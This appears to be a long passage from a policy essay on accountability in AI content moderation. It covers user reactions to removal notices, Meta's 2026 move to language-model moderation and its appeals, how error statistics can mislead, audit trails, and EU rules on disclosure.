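Zhou and colleagues examined 11.8 million removal explanations that 9.3 million Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. They estimated each user's probability of self-censorship, resistance and compliance. Self-censorship meant an unusually steep fall in posting, resistance meant that moderators kept acting against an unusually large share of the user's posts, and compliance meant neither.

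Users' average probability of compliance was 4.5 percentage points higher after a message from a bot than after one from an individual moderator, and 7.8 points higher than after one from a shared moderation-team account. Bot messages were also associated with the least self-censorship, though the relationship may not be causal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated message less personally. These results are evidence that visible automation does not always damage moderation.

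But the comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers identified bots by the words "bot" or "auto" in account names, so most may have been simple scripts rather than AI models. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as too few Reddit reputation points. Only about 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 3.8% of individual moderators' messages. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation and was larger for harmful content, but even within one type, bots may catch the obvious cases and leave the contentious ones to people.

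Users who received longer, more elaborate messages tended to resist more, and this relationship was much stronger for harmful content than for account problems. Users tended to resist less overall when the message explained causes. A short explanation may therefore work better than a long message or none, although the study can't test the effect of sending no message because every user in it had received one. Moderators might also write longer messages to users who have already caused trouble, in which case the users' resistance would explain the length of the message.

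After removals for harmful or illegal content, the average probability of compliance was 76.5%, compared with 87.8% for formatting errors. Few features of the wording reliably improved behaviour after harmful posts. A user who forgot a tag only needs to learn the rule, but people who post abuse usually already know that others object to it.

What this study counts as "compliance" can also include evasion. If a harasser learns that a slur triggered the removal and switches to a code word that the filter misses, he would appear compliant because no more of his posts are removed. Explanations that help innocent users correct mistakes can also help harassers avoid detection, so lower removal rates don't prove that a forum has become less hateful.

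In *Users' perception of media content and content moderation*, Zhu and Song (2025) found that users who considered moderation fair and transparent were more likely to report harmful posts. They may have reported more because they expected the platform to respond. Reporting posts may also have shown them more of how moderation works and improved their opinion of it.

These studies don't show that users' trust makes a platform fairer, and it could have the opposite effect. If users trust a filter that wrongly removes posts in African American English, fewer of them may appeal, leaving the platform with fewer signs that something is wrong. Well-founded distrust can prompt complaints and audits that lead a platform to correct its errors.

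### The people moderated most often

An average effect on trust can hide very different experiences among users. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that women and racial, gender and sexual minorities often have more of their content moderated than other users do. When platforms wrongly removed posts about disability, some disabled creators censored themselves or withdrew. Missed hate speech also reduces trust, because its targets feel less safe.

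Users whose posts are often wrongly removed may be right to distrust the filter. A gay man who has repeatedly lost posts containing a reclaimed slur has good evidence that the filter misclassifies such posts. A notice that quotes the slur and cites the rule clearly explains the removal, but it also confirms that the filter misclassified his post, so he might reasonably trust it less after reading the notice. Better explanations could help him appeal, but he would have good reason to trust the filter only if it wrongly removed fewer posts.

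Penn State reports that conservatives and people who distrusted others were more likely to trust AI moderation in Molina and Sundar's experiment. They may have feared biased human moderators more than faulty software. Telling users that an AI system made a decision could therefore reassure some users and alarm others, without helping either group judge how accurate the system is.

In Suzor and colleagues' reports, supporters of Donald Trump, supporters of Bernie Sanders, vegans and opponents of vaccination all thought that platforms were biased against them. An individual notice cannot show whether a platform is biased, because it covers only one decision.

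### What makes transparency useful

Suzor and colleagues conclude that information has to be specific enough to use. They want platforms to tell users which post broke the rules, which rule it broke, how the platform found the post, and which people or software made the decision. A link to the post or an extract from it would have answered the most basic question in the 108 reports where users didn't know what they had done. The researchers also want notices to remain available, since a user who dismisses a pop-up may have nothing to refer to later.

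However, full disclosure could harm other people. Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, once gave a neo-Nazi site the names of people who had complained about it, and the site's supporters then harassed them. A platform should therefore usually say that a user reported the post without naming that user. It can more safely disclose that its own software or a government flagged the post.

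A notice that cites the correct rule may still omit the instructions the moderator followed. Suzor and colleagues observed in 2019 that human moderators work from detailed internal guidelines, so in effect they enforce different rules from the ones users see. Language models can reproduce this problem. Neumann and colleagues warn that a community might write its rules openly but have AI apply them through a prompt that its moderators keep private, for fear that users would find ways around it. Members could then debate the published rule without knowing that the prompt words it differently.

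Platforms' regular transparency reports don't fill this gap. A total such as 3.4 million removals doesn't show how many were mistakes or whose posts were affected. Suzor and colleagues argue that independent researchers need detailed data on individual decisions to look for bias and compare platforms over time. Few users would read such data, but they could learn from researchers and journalists who had. Their trust would then rest on evidence about the system rather than on how persuasive its explanations are.

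## Who answers for a decision made by a model

Evidence that a filter makes mistakes helps users only if somebody has to act on it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes accountability as requiring people whom outsiders can identify, a way to question them and hold them responsible, and the possibility of consequences. It also requires records, because nobody can answer questions about a decision they can't reconstruct. In moderation, this means someone must explain a removal, take questions about it and correct it if it was wrong.

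Contestability is a user's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. A platform can have accountability without contestability, or the reverse. A platform that answers to an auditor once a year is accountable for its error rates, but a user may have no way to get a removed joke restored. If a forum's only moderator restores any post on request, his decisions are easy to contest, but no one can make him explain why he keeps removing the same kind of post.

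Without understanding a model's weights, a platform can restore a post the model removed, just as a shop can refund a customer for a faulty kettle before anyone knows why it failed.

### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose a reader of the news site writes, "My landlord actually wrote 'no Catholics'. Shame on him", and the site removes the comment. She complains, but the comment stays down. Everyone involved has an explanation that may be true. The editor who wrote the policy points out that it allows counter-speech. The engineer who turned the policy into a prompt says the prompt passed its tests. The vendor tells customers in its documentation to have people review decisions, as Microsoft does. The contractor who confirmed the removal was working to a quota and could see the model's decision on her screen.

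Ojewale and colleagues compare AI development to a supply chain, in which failures often emerge where one organisation's work meets another's. In one of their scenarios, a bank adapts a vendor's language model to answer questions about mortgages. When a customer complains months later about unsuitable advice, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with which prompt and settings, and who approved them. In many companies, that information is scattered across tracking software, configuration files and email threads.

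The platform should answer to the user, because it chose the rule, the threshold, the penalty and the model, and it can reverse a decision without the vendor's permission. The vendor can answer to the platform, under their contract, for what only the vendor controls, such as an unannounced change to the model. Speakers in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) noted that a handful of companies develop the models that smaller platforms use, so a small site may have little power to negotiate such a contract. But it can still restore a removed comment and stop using the model for a type of post that the model keeps getting wrong.

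Responsibility can also get lost inside one company. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes how a human reviewer at Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images. Software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. Each successful appeal restored one post, but apparently nobody was responsible for finding out why almost all the appeals succeeded.

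### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. The new tools use large language models, and the vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would switch only where the systems consistently did better than its existing methods, and that people would continue to make the most complex decisions.

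In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests. Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Informants said the aim was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's investment in AI, but Meta denied this. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that insiders also complained that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts and that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight.

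Even Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, had been moderating content with another company's model, Google's Gemini, and had recently told staff to switch to its own, Muse Spark. The switch removes an outside vendor from the chain of responsibility, but it doesn't help a user whose post disappeared in the spring find out which of the two models Meta used to judge it.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the cuts had left "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré recounts that one had tried to raise a problem with certain teams but found they no longer existed. An employee also said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a nuanced case. Some staff suggested that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious decisions, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). If a manager orders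 the removal of a politician's posts, other employees may know who gave the order, but when the posts disappear because someone changed a prompt, the removals can look like ordinary errors by the model.

Meta denied any political bias. It said that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It also said users could appeal. The employees had first-hand knowledge of the teams but gave no error rates, and some may have feared for their jobs. Meta had the error rates but released only two averages. It had given the same two figures in June, around the time of the switch to Muse Spark, and it isn't clear which model they describe.

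The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. These counts don't show that AI caused the increase, because a group that becomes better known receives more complaints, and political events can produce both more rule-breaking and more mistaken removals. Testing whether AI was the cause would require knowing which accounts a language model had flagged, and only Meta can find that out.

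### Appeals without a person

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

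Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. That matters for judging the new systems, but not for deciding who should have corrected the mistakes. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She could appeal in theory, but sending identity documents, complaining to a federal agency and writing to Meta employees on LinkedIn all failed until the newspaper intervened.

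Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin describes the rejection of Hanson's appeal as automated. Hanson's case may predate the policy or fall outside it, and she could not have known from the reply whether a person had read her appeal.

The Oversight Board has examined a case that, unlike these, involved hate speech. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another user reported it, then appealed when it stayed up. No human reviewed the reports or the appeals, according to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. In September 2026, ten months after the post, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video.

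A human review might not have changed the result. When the Board raised the case, Meta looked at the video and decided it broke no rule because it accused only some refugees. A minority of the Board also thought the video was not hate speech. However, a review in November would have given the councillor a reason she could dispute.

### How much of the change concerns hate speech

Meta's March announcement focuses on scams, drug sales, impersonation and sexual solicitation, and never mentions hate speech. The test results in Meta's fuller account also omit hate speech. In its enforcement report for the first half of 2026, Meta credited language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook, but did not credit them with reducing hateful conduct.

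Meta said that the new systems understand coded words and would expand to more policy areas. The Financial Times figure of nine in ten covers only "certain content types", which accounts of its report do not identify. Language models probably already judge some hate speech on Meta's platforms, but the share is unknown.

An earlier change had a clearer effect on hate speech. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules, stopped searching for most hateful posts and began to rely on user reports. Fortune reported that Meta still bans Holocaust denial and blackface. But according to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), it deleted every mention of the offline violence that hate speech might cause.

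Meta acted on 5.8 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. In July 2026 an Australian royal commissioner asked Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, for a plausible explanation of the drop. "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate," he replied, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. He added that Meta's old approach had wrongly removed posts by Jewish users speaking out against antisemitism.

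The drop came before the March 2026 announcement, so the shift to language models is unlikely to be the main cause. People becoming less hateful doesn't seem to explain it either. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a report that found hateful comments aimed at lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after Meta reduced moderation.

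Meta could estimate how much of the drop came from each change if it had saved its old settings. It could take a random sample of posts from 2025, judge them under the rules and threshold of December 2024, and then apply the new rules and threshold one at a time. A platform that doesn't save its old settings can't give a good answer, even if its representative wants to.

### What an average can hide

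A figure such as "13% fewer mistakes" is relative. If human reviewers got 100 decisions wrong, the new systems would get 87 wrong, but the figure doesn't reveal how many decisions it took to produce those errors. It also combines every language and every policy area in the test. In this invented example, a platform replaces its reviewers with a model:

| | Share of posts | Errors before | Errors after |
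|---|---|---|---|
| **Main language** | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| **All other languages** | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| **Total** | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The new total is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, which is 13% lower than before. The platform could truthfully announce 13% fewer mistakes even though speakers of the other languages now face 50% more. There is no evidence that this happened at Meta, but its employees complained particularly about languages other than English, and we can't tell from the two averages Meta released whether they were right.

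Meta's figure for wrongful enforcement has the same weakness. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a global precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. If 2% of all enforcement actions were for hate speech and half of those were wrong, they would lower overall precision by less than one percentage point. Overall precision could therefore be 91% whether Meta's decisions about hate speech were very good or very poor.

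The choice of denominator also affects how the errors look. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. This divides the mistakes by all posts, nearly all of which nobody would have considered removing. Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and 0.1% of every 100 billion is 100 million, so a small percentage can still mean many wrongful removals, though the true number may be far lower.

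Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, its estimate of how much rule-breaking content people see. If similar models remove hate speech and measure what remains, hate speech that uses a code word neither model detects will be missing from the estimate. Even a change in human labelling can affect the estimate. Meta attributed an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to better training for its reviewers. Human labellers should therefore check a random sample of the posts that the measuring model classifies as harmless.

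### What outside groups have asked for

The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts are binding on Meta, but Meta only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations, not adopt them, according to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), an assessment of how AI models protect free expression. Meta says it has committed to 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, counting those whose feasibility it has only promised to explore.

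Days after the March announcement, the Board's four co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less harm to human reviewers. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs also asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They wanted independent oversight and regular audits based on actual performance, whether people or AI make the decisions.

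By October the Board had received early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. It opened an inquiry and asked the public how platforms should send cases to human reviewers, handle appeals and test their models. Its report is meant to guide all companies. The access lets the Board ask better questions than an outsider with a user account could. But unless Meta lets it publish the evidence, users will have to trust the Board's conclusions much as they now trust Meta's.

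The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published eight recommendations on automated moderation in July 2026. It wants automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, and it wants humans to decide appeals promptly. It says companies should disclose when they use automation, check it for bias and audit their vendors against the same principles. EFF also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly. It accepts that automation can spare people from viewing horrific material, but points out that the workers who train the models have to look at similar material.

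EFF is mostly concerned with wrongful removals, while CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, focuses more on hate that platforms miss. CyberWell's comment to the Oversight Board cites an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz under the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. CyberWell also complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings, and asks whether language models will catch hate in usernames, comments and audio.

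EFF's and CyberWell's concerns call for some of the same evidence. A platform could address both by counting wrongful removals and missed hate speech in each language, and separately for its largest accounts. The concerns conflict when the platform sets its threshold, because catching more coded hate usually means removing more innocent emojis. Accountability can't remove that conflict, but it means someone has to defend the chosen threshold.

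### A record of each decision

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a chronological record that nobody can alter without leaving signs. It covers technical events, such as a new model version, and also who approved them and why. For a hate speech decision, a useful entry would include:

| What the platform records | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|
| **The post and any context sent with it** | Whether the model had the news story |
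| **Policy and prompt versions** | Which wording of the rule applied |
| **Model name and version** | Whether the model has changed since |
| **Score and threshold** | How close the decision was |
| **Label and stated reason** | Whether the user's notice matches them |
| **Any human review** | Whether a person made or only confirmed the decision |
| **Who approved the prompt and threshold** | Whom to question |

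Pinned model versions make such entries more useful. The platform should also record decisions to leave reported posts up, because otherwise the councillor in the fake video could learn that her report had failed but not how.

At two kilobytes each, entries for the 1.2 million removals on Facebook in one quarter would take up only about 2.4 gigabytes. Getting several organisations to use compatible records is harder than storing them. Ojewale and colleagues designed their method to work even when some of the information is missing, since no single company controls a model from pretraining to use. They also built an open-source tool to show that the logging is practical, though this isn't evidence that companies with such records treat users better.

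The main objection to keeping a log of removed posts is privacy, because it would contain people's worst remarks alongside innocent ones that a model misclassified. A platform could restrict access, delete the text once the time for appeals has passed, and keep the rest of each entry for statistics. But after the text is deleted, nobody could recheck the old decisions under a better definition of hate speech.

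An audit trail also can't explain how the weights produced a score, and a company can enter false information even if nobody can alter the record later. The trail is most useful against confusion and forgetfulness. An outside auditor could catch some deliberate falsehoods by comparing a sample of entries with what users received.

### Publishing errors by language and group

Suppose a platform samples 1,000 removed posts in each of 50 languages and has three people judge each post. At a minute per judgement, the 150,000 judgements would take 2,500 hours, or about a month's work for 17 people. This would be a small expense for Meta but an unreasonable one for a hobby forum, which could instead have two members recheck its last 100 removals.

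Such a sample measures only wrongful removals, and measuring missed hate speech takes more labelling. To compare groups, the platform can record which group a post is about, so it doesn't have to guess its users' religion or sexuality.

If a platform reveals that it misses three-quarters of hate speech in Amharic, harassers might exploit the gap. Those who speak Amharic have probably noticed it already, but others could machine-translate their abuse into Amharic. To reduce this risk, the platform could publish only broad ranges for missed hate speech and give auditors the exact figures, while still publishing the exact share of mistaken removals.

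If companies have no duty to publish, the public may depend on leaks. According to EFF, documents leaked by a former Meta employee showed that the company's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, which no one could have guessed from a global average.

### Sending hard cases to people

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which cases are hard, so a platform should also use what it has learned from past errors. It could send a post to a person if the model has a high measured error rate in that language, if the post contains a word that some groups reclaim, or if the model changes its verdict when a reviewer adds the surrounding conversation.

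Appeals can reveal further hard cases. A rule that suspended automatic removal once 15 of the first 20 appeals succeeded would almost certainly have stopped the removals of the Colombian cartoon early. The same rule could apply to a phrase or a version of a prompt. Organised users might try to trigger it by filing appeals in bulk, but only successful appeals would count.

Sending too many posts to human reviewers would bring back the slow, traumatic work that platforms say they want to end. But a platform still needs enough reviewers who know the languages and the policy. If it dismisses them while the model is doing well, it may have nobody to judge hard cases when a war or an election changes how people use words.

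### Appeals to someone who can overrule the model

During the war in Gaza, Meta removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and rejected the user's appeal. According to the Oversight Board, Meta made both decisions automatically, based on a classifier's score. An appeal like this can correct few mistakes, because the same system is likely to repeat them.

Human review of appeals can reduce errors even if, by Meta's figures, people make more mistakes than the new systems do. The result depends on how many of the appealed removals were wrong. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 appealed removals were mistakes, and that a reviewer judges 90% of posts correctly, whatever the model decided. The reviewer restores 270 of the 300 posts removed by mistake, but also restores 70 of the 700 that deserved removal. The number of wrong decisions falls from 300 to 100.

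If only 50 of the 1,000 removals had been mistakes, the reviewer would correct 45 and wrongly restore 95, so the number of wrong decisions would double from 50 to 100. In general, if *w* is the share of appealed removals that were wrong and *q* is the reviewer's accuracy, the appeals reduce the number of errors when

*qw* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* > 1 − *q*

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time therefore helps if more than one in ten appealed removals was a mistake. About 9% of Facebook's actions overall are already mistaken, and people who have broken no rule have more reason to appeal, so human review of appeals should usually help. But contested posts are harder to judge than average. If the reviewer's accuracy on them falls to 75%, review helps only if more than a quarter of the appealed removals were mistakes.

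A reviewer can judge independently only if the platform allows it. People often follow an AI's wrong suggestion, as the German reporting experiment showed. The reviewer should therefore see the post, its context and the user's argument first, and the model's verdict only after recording a judgement. She also needs enough time and the authority to restore the post without a supervisor's approval. The platform can test this process by secretly including posts that experts have already judged harmless and counting how many the reviewers restore.

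Users can help by supplying context. At the Board's suggestion, Meta let people who appealed choose a reason for their post. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals, and eight in ten users chose a reason. A third of those said they had been joking, and a fifth said they wanted to raise awareness. Some were surely lying, but a reviewer who knows that a user claims to have been joking can check the post for signs of a joke.

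Seven million appeals a month would be expensive to review. At three minutes each, they would take 350,000 hours, or the work of more than 2,300 people at 150 hours a month. The current cost would probably be much lower because Meta now removes far less hate speech. Even if users appealed all 1.2 million of Facebook's removals in the third quarter of 2025, about 133 people could handle them at the same pace. Meta would need more people to cover Instagram, training, dozens of languages, and appeals from users who reported hateful posts that it left up.

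AI can make parts of the process easier. Meta says its support assistant can show people why the company took a post down and help them follow an appeal, and that it typically answers in under five seconds. But such tools need their own safeguards. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

Even a good appeal process corrects only a fraction of the mistakes. If a platform wrongly removes 10,000 posts, users appeal one in five, and reviewers recognise 60% of the appealed mistakes, the platform restores 1,200 posts and 8,800 stay down. It could find more of these by checking similar removals whenever an appeal succeeds. For example, if a reviewer restores the comment about the landlord's "no Catholics" sign, the platform can search its log for other removed posts that quoted the same words and review them without waiting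 for their authors to appeal.

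## What the law requires platforms and vendors to disclose

Few platforms would volunteer everything in such a log, so users depend heavily on what the law makes companies disclose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has the most demanding rules, which have applied in full since February 2024. Its duties increase with the size of the service. Every company that stores users' posts must explain its removals. Online platforms other than small businesses must also handle complaints and send their moderation decisions to a public database. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for independent audits and open some of their data to researchers.

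The news site from the earlier example would probably be exempt from most of these duties, because the Act's preamble suggests that a newspaper's comment section can be a minor feature of a news service rather than an online platform. The site would still have to give reasons for removing a comment, but would not have to run the complaint system that the Act prescribes. Facebook has all of these duties. Suppose the reader posts the remark about the cashiers on Facebook, under a link to the story, and a model removes it.

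### One removed comment under EU law

Article 14 requires a service's terms to describe its moderation tools, including "algorithmic decision-making and human review". Meta could probably comply by saying in general terms that it uses AI to find and remove posts. The article does not require it to name a model or publish a prompt.

Once Meta removes the comment, Article 17 entitles the commenter to a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule and the facts behind the decision, explain how to challenge it, and disclose any use of software to find or judge the comment. The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that this standard has no benchmark, so platforms in effect decide how much detail to give. A notice could cite the rule and mention automation without giving the model's score or the threshold.

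The commenter then has at least six months to complain under Article 20. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. This rules out a fully automated rejection like the one in the Al-Shifa case, but the wording might still allow a contractor to spend ten seconds confirming the model's second decision. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right to complain.

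If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the commenter go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. She pays little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. It can judge whether the comment broke Meta's rule without knowing anything about the model, but its decision doesn't bind Meta.

Researchers approved by a regulator can request internal data under Article 40 to study risks to society, including harm to fundamental rights. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A research team could ask Meta for a sample of removed comments with their scores. Meta could object that releasing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it would have to propose an alternative. Regulators have broader powers and can require Meta to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms.

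| | What EU law provides | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **User** | The rule, any use of automation and how to complain | The model, its version, the score and the threshold |
| **Researcher** | Public reports, the database entry and possibly internal data | The comment and its score, unless a data request succeeds |
| **Regulator** | Internal data and an explanation of the system | The training data of a rented model, and why the weights produced the score |

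Article 37 also requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly audit of whether they met their legal duties, and to give the auditor access to their data and premises. The Act sets no maximum error rate for moderation, so a platform with a high error rate could still pass the reporting part of the audit if it published the rate correctly.

### How platforms count errors

Article 15 requires regular public reports on moderation. For automated tools, these must include indicators of accuracy and the "possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and to give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language.

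Reporting error rates for each official EU language goes well beyond the global averages that Meta publishes elsewhere, and it would show whether a filter works worse in Bulgarian than in English. But the duty doesn't cover Arabic, which many people in the EU speak, because it is not an official EU language. The Act also doesn't require separate error rates for posts about Muslims, Jews or gay people, so a platform could comply fully without showing whether its filter treats these groups equally.

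The figures also depend on how a platform counts its errors. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 2,500 of the mistakes, and reviewers restore 1,500 posts. Dividing restored posts by removals gives an error rate of 1.5%. Experts checking a random sample of the removals would find a rate of about 10%. The 1.5% figure would fall if the platform made appeals harder to file.

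### What the public database leaves out

Under Article 24, platforms send their statements of reasons to the Transparency Database, which anyone can search. Each entry follows a 35-field template. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* explains that platforms must choose one of 17 broad categories, three of which are catch-alls, but can leave the fields for more specific descriptions blank. It also cites research that found most entries reported only a breach of the platform's terms.

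The public entry cannot contain personal data and doesn't reproduce the removed post. For the comment about the cashiers, it might show that Facebook removed a piece of text under its own terms with the help of software. Researchers could count millions of such entries to measure how much platforms remove, but they couldn't use them to measure how often platforms are wrong, because they couldn't read the posts.

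*Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examines what records of decisions need to preserve, graded 25 real public entries, each from a different platform. A language model did the first round of grading, and the author checked it. Only five entries recorded that the platform did not consider the content illegal. This matters for hate speech because an accusation of breaking the law is more serious than one of breaking a platform's rules. The study examined only the public entries, and the notices that users received may have been more informative.

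Every database entry has to state whether the decision was automated. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation around an election, describes separate fields for whether software found the content and whether it made the decision. These fields should at least show how much moderation platforms automate. However, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes contradictions between the database and the platforms' own transparency reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database. X reported some automation in its reports but none in the database.

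The platforms may have defined automation differently in the two places. For example, a company might describe decisions as partly automated if a person wrote the rule or checked a sample of them. Whatever the reason, a user who looked up these platforms in the database would have got the wrong impression of how often software made the final decision.

Vague entries also make it hard to detect changes in moderation. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) analysed 1.58 billion actions by eight platforms over eight months around the 2024 European Parliament election. It found no significant change in how the platforms enforced their rules, so either they had not adapted to the election or they had adapted in ways the database didn't record.

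### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act. Regulators objected that X's blue checkmarks could mislead users about who was behind an account and expose them to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The decision also covered X's advertising archive and the obstacles X had created for researchers seeking public data. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X.

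In the case closest to hate speech appeals, the Commission reached the preliminary view in October 2025 that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises to fix these problems legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users who appeal will get a text box to explain themselves and can attach up to three files.

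The Commission opened the case on April 30, 2024, according to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta avoided a possible fine by committing to the changes. It has four months to make them, so they may arrive nearly three years after the case opened. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the improvements superficial and notes that wrongful account bans remain a problem.

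The Commission has also reached preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design in July 2026 and scam advertisements in December. Its 2026 findings against TikTok concerned addictive design in February, children's privacy in July (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*), and the "For You" feed in November. The companies can still respond to these preliminary findings, which are not final decisions.

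None of these cases concerns how often a model misjudges hate speech. Proving that a classifier treats groups unequally is much harder than proving that a form takes 11 clicks to reach, but the scam case suggests how the Commission could try to do it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for failing to properly assess and reduce a known risk. The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess risks to free expression and non-discrimination, so the Commission could make a similar argument if Meta knew that a filter removed harmless posts about Muslims far more often than other harmless posts and did nothing. A confirmed breach could cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

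### What a vendor has to disclose

The Digital Services Act places these duties on the companies that host posts. A vendor that only rents out a moderation model doesn't have to publish its error rates or explain a score to a user. During an investigation of a very large platform, the Commission can demand information from other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, possibly including the vendor. That power doesn't help a small forum choose between two moderation services.

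Vendors have separate duties under the EU's AI Act (SpringLex, 2024). Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of the content used in training and to keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators. They must also give information to businesses that build these models into their own AI systems.

Annex XII lists the minimum that those businesses must receive, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. That would fill some of the gaps the transparency index found. But the list doesn't include error rates, so a platform could receive every required document and still not know how often the model mistakes counter-speech for hate. Regulators can see more, including any methods the developer used to detect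 bias in the data, but they don't have to pass it on to the platform.

Article 53 entitles businesses that build systems on general-purpose models to documentation about those models, so many vendors of moderation services may owe their customers nothing under it. A classifier such as Perspective, which only returns scores, is probably too narrow to count as a general-purpose model. OpenAI's moderation service uses GPT-4o, which is general-purpose, but OpenAI built the service itself, so a site that only sends comments to it has no right to the documentation. A platform that writes its own moderation prompt for a rented general-purpose model has a better claim because it is building a system.

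Open-weight models don't necessarily come with better documentation. Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from the duty to provide documentation to regulators and business customers, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but did not propose removing the Article 53 duties. The high-risk rules are stricter and cover accuracy, logging and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring and predicting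 crime, but not content moderation.

### Free speech limits in the United States

American lawmakers have less room to require disclosure, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Courts apply a lenient test, known as *Zauderer* after a 1985 Supreme Court case, to some commercial disclosures. Under this test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. Much of the argument over moderation reports is about whether they count as "purely factual and uncontroversial."

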